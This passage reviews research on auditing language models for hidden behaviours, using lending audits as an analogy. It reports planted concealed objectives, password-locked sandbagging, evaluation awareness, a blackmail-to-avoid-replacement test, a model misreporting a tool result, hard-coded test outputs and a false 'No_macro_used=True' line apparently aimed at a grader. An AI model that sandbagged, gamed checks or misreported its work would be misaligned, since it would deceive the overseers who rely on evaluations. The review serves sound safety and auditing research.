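Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired this objective. It first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it did.

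An auditor could notice the chocolate or the missing medical advice from the outputs alone, but finding out what connected them was difficult. An auditor of a lender might face the same task if the lender's model rejected more applicants from one district and also favoured certain employers, since both patterns could have a single cause.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the study. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the model's training data, which a lender using another company's model would usually not have.

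### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, because results from a single model cannot show which auditing tools work in general. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which gave four models per behaviour.

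| Purpose | Method | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the behaviour | Conversations | 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones |
| Plant the behaviour | Documents | 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour appeared |
| Prevent confessions | Supervised fine-tuning | Replies that reveal nothing |
| Prevent confessions | KTO, a stronger method | The same replies as good examples, and real confessions as bad ones |

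The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because someone using the audit would still have to work out which one. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, for a total of 896 per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
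|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. In text completion, the model continues a passage without the usual user and assistant markers. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second model generated many varied prompts, because the agent used them poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

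The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. How well they worked depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

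A tool can make an audit worse by supplying false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the auditing agents spent time investigating these. In other runs, the agents failed to use a real clue from the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of looking for hard-coded results.

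In one of the planted behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Like discrimination by a lender, this behaviour depended on who was asking. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. User sampling with a helper revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The autoencoder, lens and oracle tools had read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may have contained nothing to trigger the behaviour. An auditor who read the vectors of a few ordinary loan files could miss a bias against one group for the same reason.

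White-box tools did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But with two of the text-only tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and these results seem to weaken that claim. However, the best text-only tools needed more access than a chat window gives, and a lender that rents a model may be unable to remove the chat markers or write part of a reply. The white-box agents could read and steer activations but could not retrain the model, although Casper and colleagues count retraining as part of white-box access.

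### Models that hide what they can do

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its real ability during an evaluation. Retraining the model was more useful to the auditors than any other technique.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged, doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove they still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging.

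In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and used transcripts, prompting and deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. The red team had trained sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them. The blue team had trouble deciding which of the contradictory evidence to trust.

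In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training improved some benign models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging, and the team classified only two of the five correctly.

The study had one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, which is too few for a reliable error rate. But the false accusations show why an auditing game should include innocent models. Without them, a method that flagged every lender would get a perfect score. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates do not show how often an agent would accuse an innocent model.

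### Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, on the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. It could talk to the model and had various combinations of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search tool for the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, rather than only list the habits.

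Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

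The researchers trained the NLA only on generic text, so that it could not repeat the incriminating documents from its own training data. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, which had already trained on those documents. Some mentions of reward-model bias may therefore have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation. Because the verbalizer inherited its knowledge of the bias from the model, these mentions are still good evidence of what the model has learned, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge influenced a particular answer.

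The benefit of NLAs also depended on the setup. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could also search the later stages were less successful because they searched mainly those stages.

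### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A prejudice that a lending model learned from ordinary text during its main training could be spread much more widely.

How a behaviour is planted also strongly affects the result. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of AuditBench model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which kind is more like a future model with a natural fault. Taylor and colleagues note that natural sandbagging could be easier to detect if the model reasoned about it in writing, or harder if the model adapted to resist the auditors. A success rate from a game is therefore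 useful for comparing tools on the same models, but not for estimating the chance of catching a biased lender.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Audits of real models have no known correct answers to check against, so investigators need another way to confirm what they find. Anthropic's researchers were able to confirm findings in several cases when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

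Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never any other foreign language.

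Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Finding them is much stronger evidence than the NLA's descriptions alone, although the most direct test would be to retrain the model without them. An auditor who found that an applicant's surname affected decisions could look for a similar cause, but only with access to the training data.

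### The tool result that the model ignored

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

The output alone does not show whether the model had planned to mislead the user or had just relied on its own calculation. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

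An attribution graph supports the first part of this explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Two quite different methods therefore point to the same source for 491. The conclusion about deception is less certain, because NLA descriptions can leave things out.

A similar fault would matter in lending. Suppose a calculator gives a model the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but the model uses its own estimate. The log would contain the correct ratio, and an auditor might wrongly assume the decision depended on it.

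### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered its activations away from evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues warn that side effects of the steering are difficult to rule out as the cause of such a change.

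A lending model might detect that two applications differing in one detail are a fairness test, and treat them more equally than it would treat real applicants.

Opus 4.6 showed signs of unspoken awareness that it was being tested in a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never suggested that the scenario was a test. But an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

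Nobody can directly observe whether the model took the scenario for a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make this more or less likely, and checked whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test.

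| Comparison | Expected result | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | More awareness in tests | Over 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and 4% (2 of 50) in internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | More or less awareness | The expected change in all six evaluations |
| More realistic versions of the prompts | Less awareness | Equal or lower in all 11 evaluations, but several differences could be noise |

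In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

The comparison with real use is needed because the counting rule can turn rare errors into many false alarms. If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the rule would flag about 4.9% of all transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

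The other two controls have weaknesses. More realistic prompts contain different text, so an NLA that inferred a test from the text would give the same result. Steering adds a test-related vector to the activations that the NLA reads, so its descriptions would automatically change somewhat. Together, the three results still make it likely that the NLA detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they do not show how strong the awareness was. In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

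A small experiment on rewards gave more direct evidence. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt, and steered the model with this edit as they had in the rabbit experiment. The model gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, so the description had captured something that could influence the answer.

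Internal readings can also suggest a motive for behaviour that is already visible. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone who compared the script with the instructions could see this was false. The NLA descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader.

### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

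*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic's evidence included interpretability work, simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing. METR agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. It was uncertain about the further claim that the model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment, because the model might have recognised the artificial scenarios as tests and the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although the infrastructure and the checks for cheating differed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because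 the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR recommended reserving some assessment techniques and never using them while developing a model. Otherwise, a good result might show only that the developers had fixed the particular problems those techniques detect. The same precaution would make sense for a probe that a lender uses to check its own model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered newer models. It argued that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment was very unlikely, but listed as a limitation that the models might have more evaluation awareness than expected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities,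 and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The terms of these reviews limited their independence. Anthropic could veto publication of both, though it did not. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR was judging Anthropic's account of its investigations rather than reading the models' activations itself. Still, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need internal documents as well as access to the model. Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

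### More modest aims for interpretability

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain a whole model. Nanda and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change in December 2025. They were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, which still seemed far off to them because sparse autoencoders had persistent reconstruction errors, models could compensate for components that researchers removed, and long reasoning and tool use made the computation more complicated.

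The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by reconstruction error and sparsity. They later found it hard to say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from tasks with a checkable result. For example, they expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When the question is clear, they recommend building a dataset to answer it and trying the simplest methods first.

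An auditor who suspects that neighbourhood affects loan decisions can reasonably start by swapping the census tract, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and turn to internal methods if the swap reveals an effect that nobody can explain. Internal methods may also suggest other influences to test.

Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The interpretability team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Another is the growing need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up prohibited actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model represented internally when it acted.

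According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already builds production monitors on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Its researchers can search the training data and train new versions of the model to test an explanation, which a lender's auditor could rarely do.
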